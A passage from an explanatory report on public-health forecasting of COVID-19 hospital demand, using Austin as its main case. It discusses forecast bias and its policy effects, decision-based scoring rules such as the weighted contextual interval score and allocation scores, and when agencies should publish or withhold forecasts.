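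It is less clear how much the bias affected policy. Sudhakar and colleagues write that the forecasts shaped decisions, including staged lockdowns, "to a significant extent". But the city's stages depended on observed admissions, so a forecast that was too high could not trigger one by itself. Modeling did influence the thresholds. When hospitals cut their estimate of ICU capacity from 331 beds to 200 in October 2020, Yang and colleagues reran their analysis and concluded that the two strictest stages should start earlier. The city entered the strictest stage under the revised thresholds on December 23, and ICU patients peaked at 190 on January 12.

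The forecasts influenced other decisions more directly. Fox, Lachmann and colleagues, who developed the model, say in *Real-time pandemic surveillance using hospital admissions and mobility data* (2022) that it contributed to the stay-at-home order of March 2020, mask mandates and the opening of an overflow care site in a convention center. The stay-at-home order and the city's mask order of June 2020 came before the first forecast that Sudhakar and colleagues evaluated, so the errors in the table can't show whether over-forecasting contributed to them. The care site, which opened on January 9, 2021, three days before the ICU peak, is a clearer case. If the forecasts were too high then, the city may have prepared more space than it needed. But with 190 patients and room for 200, many planners would have wanted extra space.

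Fox and colleagues also found that their model tended to forecast too much demand, particularly at peaks. Its 95% intervals for three weeks ahead contained 87.9% of the daily hospital counts and 87.0% of the ICU counts. The largest errors came shortly after the city entered its strictest stage. Fox and colleagues suggest that the forecasts may have contributed to their own errors, because city leaders publicized the pessimistic ones to encourage caution, and the model reflected the resulting change in behavior only after a delay.

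If a forecast prompts action that reduces cases, some of the measured bias reflects a successful warning. Evaluators can't distinguish this effect from model error using only forecasts and outcomes. Forecasters could help by stating which policy each forecast assumes. Evaluators could then calculate bias separately for periods when the policy stayed the same, although people may also become more careful without an order.

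The harm from over-forecasting is equally hard to estimate. Sudhakar and colleagues cite the loss of 1.2 million jobs in Texas but don't connect them to forecast errors. Yang and colleagues report that the Austin area spent fewer days under certain state-ordered restrictions that winter than any of the other 21 areas they compared. This makes it harder to argue that the forecasts led to unusually long restrictions overall, though it doesn't show that the alert system was the reason for the fewer days.

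### Scores based on how people use forecasts

General accuracy scores keep growing as a forecast gets worse, but a decision may already have failed. Marshall, Parker and Gardner (2024), in *When are predictions useful?*, propose the weighted contextual interval score (WCIS) to reflect this. The user chooses a limit δ, the largest error that still leaves the forecast useful. For a point forecast x and an observation y, the score is

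min(|x − y| / δ, 1)

A score of 0 is a perfect forecast and 1 is a useless one. For quantile forecasts, each prediction interval gets a score of

min(α/(2δ) × IS(α), 1)

where IS(α) is the interval score defined earlier. The WCIS is the plain average of these scores and the score of the median.

Suppose a hospital can cope with a forecast error of up to 20 beds. Over four weeks, one model has errors of 0, 0, 0 and −90 beds, and another is 21 beds too low every week. The second model has the lower mean absolute error, at 21 beds compared with 22.5. But with δ = 20, the first model scores 0.25 because its error exceeds 20 beds in one week out of four, while the second scores 1 because its error exceeds 20 beds every week.

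Marshall and colleagues first applied the score to a neural network that forecast COVID-19 bed occupancy in 42 Maryland hospitals. They set δ to the number of beds each hospital could typically add or remove before the forecast date. Forecasts 14 days ahead generally scored better than those 2 days ahead, despite being less certain, because hospitals had more time to correct a mistake. The US hub ensemble's forecasts of state hospitalizations four weeks ahead were substantially less useful during surges and declines, and their usefulness varied less between states than over time. Marshall and colleagues scored only one model in each test, so they did not show whether the WCIS would change the ranking of competing models.

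The WCIS can't detect regional bias because it treats errors in both directions alike. Forecasters who tried to minimize it could also introduce bias. In the earlier example with equally likely outcomes of 80, 90, 110 and 200, and with δ = 20, any forecast from 80 to 90 has an expected score of 0.625, compared with 0.75 for the median, 100. Forecasting low scores best because the cap removes most of the penalty for missing the outcome of 200. Marshall and colleagues warn that forecasters could game the score, and recommend it only for evaluating past forecasts.

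Allocation scoring rules are based on a different decision, how to divide a fixed supply. The evaluator divides the supply according to each model's forecasts and counts the patients who go without. The score is how many more patients go without than would have under perfect foresight. In a constructed example, two regions each need 100 beds and the evaluator divides the supply in proportion to the forecasts.

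| | Model 1 | Model 2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Forecasts | 90 and 110 | 60 and 60 |
| Mean absolute error | 10 | 40 |
| Avoidable shortage with 100 beds | 0 | 0 |
| Avoidable shortage with 200 beds | 10 | 0 |
| Avoidable shortage with 300 beds | 0 | 0 |

Model 2 is much less accurate but gives the better allocation when there are 200 beds. With 100 beds, both regions use every bed they receive under either split, and with 300 there are enough for everyone. Model 2's allocation is therefore better only when supply is close to total need, here between about 182 and 222 beds. A model that scores well on allocation may still be unsuitable for other decisions. For example, Model 2's forecasts would badly mislead a state deciding how many beds to buy.

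### What health agencies should ask for and publish

An agency that gives forecasts to local planners should ask the forecaster for the results of the audit described earlier, including the intervals and the number of separate waves. Planners also need to know how often the outcome stayed within the quantile they use. A published record for one region, two weeks ahead, could look like this (the numbers are invented):

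| Phase when the forecast was made | Typical error | 95% interval | Weeks with need at or below the 0.8 quantile |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rising | −25% | −39% to −8% | 55% |
| Falling | +12% | −5% to +31% | 86% |
| Quiet | +2% | −6% to +11% | 81% |

The forecasts are too low in rising phases, when a planner who prepares for the 0.8 quantile would face a shortage in 45% of weeks instead of 20%. For falling phases, the interval includes zero, so the direction of any bias is uncertain.

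Results from Austin support judging forecasts separately in each phase of an epidemic. Over the first year, Fox and colleagues' model and three simpler ones had similar errors in their point forecasts. Two of the simpler models, both purely statistical, did well in stable periods but failed to predict rapid growth and decline. A hospital that chose among the four models by average error would have missed how they differed in the periods that mattered most to it.

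Existing guidance covers the general principles of evaluating and using models. The CDC's *Modeling Handbook* is meant to help officials without a modeling background understand and evaluate models, and its chapter *Modeling across different time horizons* warns that using a model for the wrong horizon can lead to inaccurate conclusions. *Understanding and Assessing Quantitative Modelling Research* (2024), a guide from Canada's National Collaborating Centre for Infectious Diseases (NCCID), gives health professionals questions to ask about a model and its use in real settings. *Applying infectious disease forecasting to public health* comes closest to addressing bias, arguing that federal, state and local officials must understand how well forecasts have performed in the past. A national average doesn't show local officials how well forecasts have performed in their own area.

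Each region's record of forecast bias should appear next to its forecast, in plain language. ASTHO, the association of US state and territorial health officials, advises agencies to avoid jargon and to give frequent updates on changes in local risk. "In past waves, these forecasts were usually about a quarter too low for this county while admissions were rising" would meet that standard better than a bias score of −0.4. *Infectious disease modeling for public health practice* (2025) warns that modelers frequently misrepresent uncertainty, which undermines trust among officials and the public. Some places would need little new infrastructure to publish these records. California already publishes forecasts by state, region and county, with publicly downloadable data, according to the Center for Health Security's *June Summer Series 2026* (2026).

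### When to withhold a forecast

An agency need not withhold a forecast just because it has a known bias. If the bias is stable and well measured, the agency can publish a corrected version alongside the original. Withholding makes more sense when the forecast has done worse than a simple alternative for the same region, horizon and phase, judged by the consequences for planners. The alternative could be the persistence baseline with intervals based on its own past errors. The CDC did this broadly when it stopped posting case forecasts in December 2021. An agency can also withhold forecasts more selectively, for example by publishing those for one and two weeks ahead but not three and four.

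Agencies should also withhold a forecast when its input data become unreliable. On February 1, 2021, Austin reported almost 6,000 old cases at once, and two weeks later a severe freeze largely stopped reporting. Without correction, these counts would enter a model as a huge surge followed by a collapse. Whether to withhold a forecast is less clear when a new variant appears or policy changes suddenly, because planners need forecasts most at such times. The agency could then publish scenarios, state their assumptions, and explain that the past record may no longer apply.

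Withholding a region's forecast can also cause problems, since planners still have to decide how many beds to prepare. Many will assume that the latest count will continue, which is too low in a growing epidemic. If the forecasts are used to divide a shared supply, dropping one region can also distort every region's share. For example, using last week's count for a fast-growing region and model forecasts for the rest would send that region too few beds. It is safer to switch all regions to the same simple rule until the problem is fixed. Agencies should set the conditions for withholding forecasts before the season starts, so that nobody can suspect them of hiding an unwelcome one.
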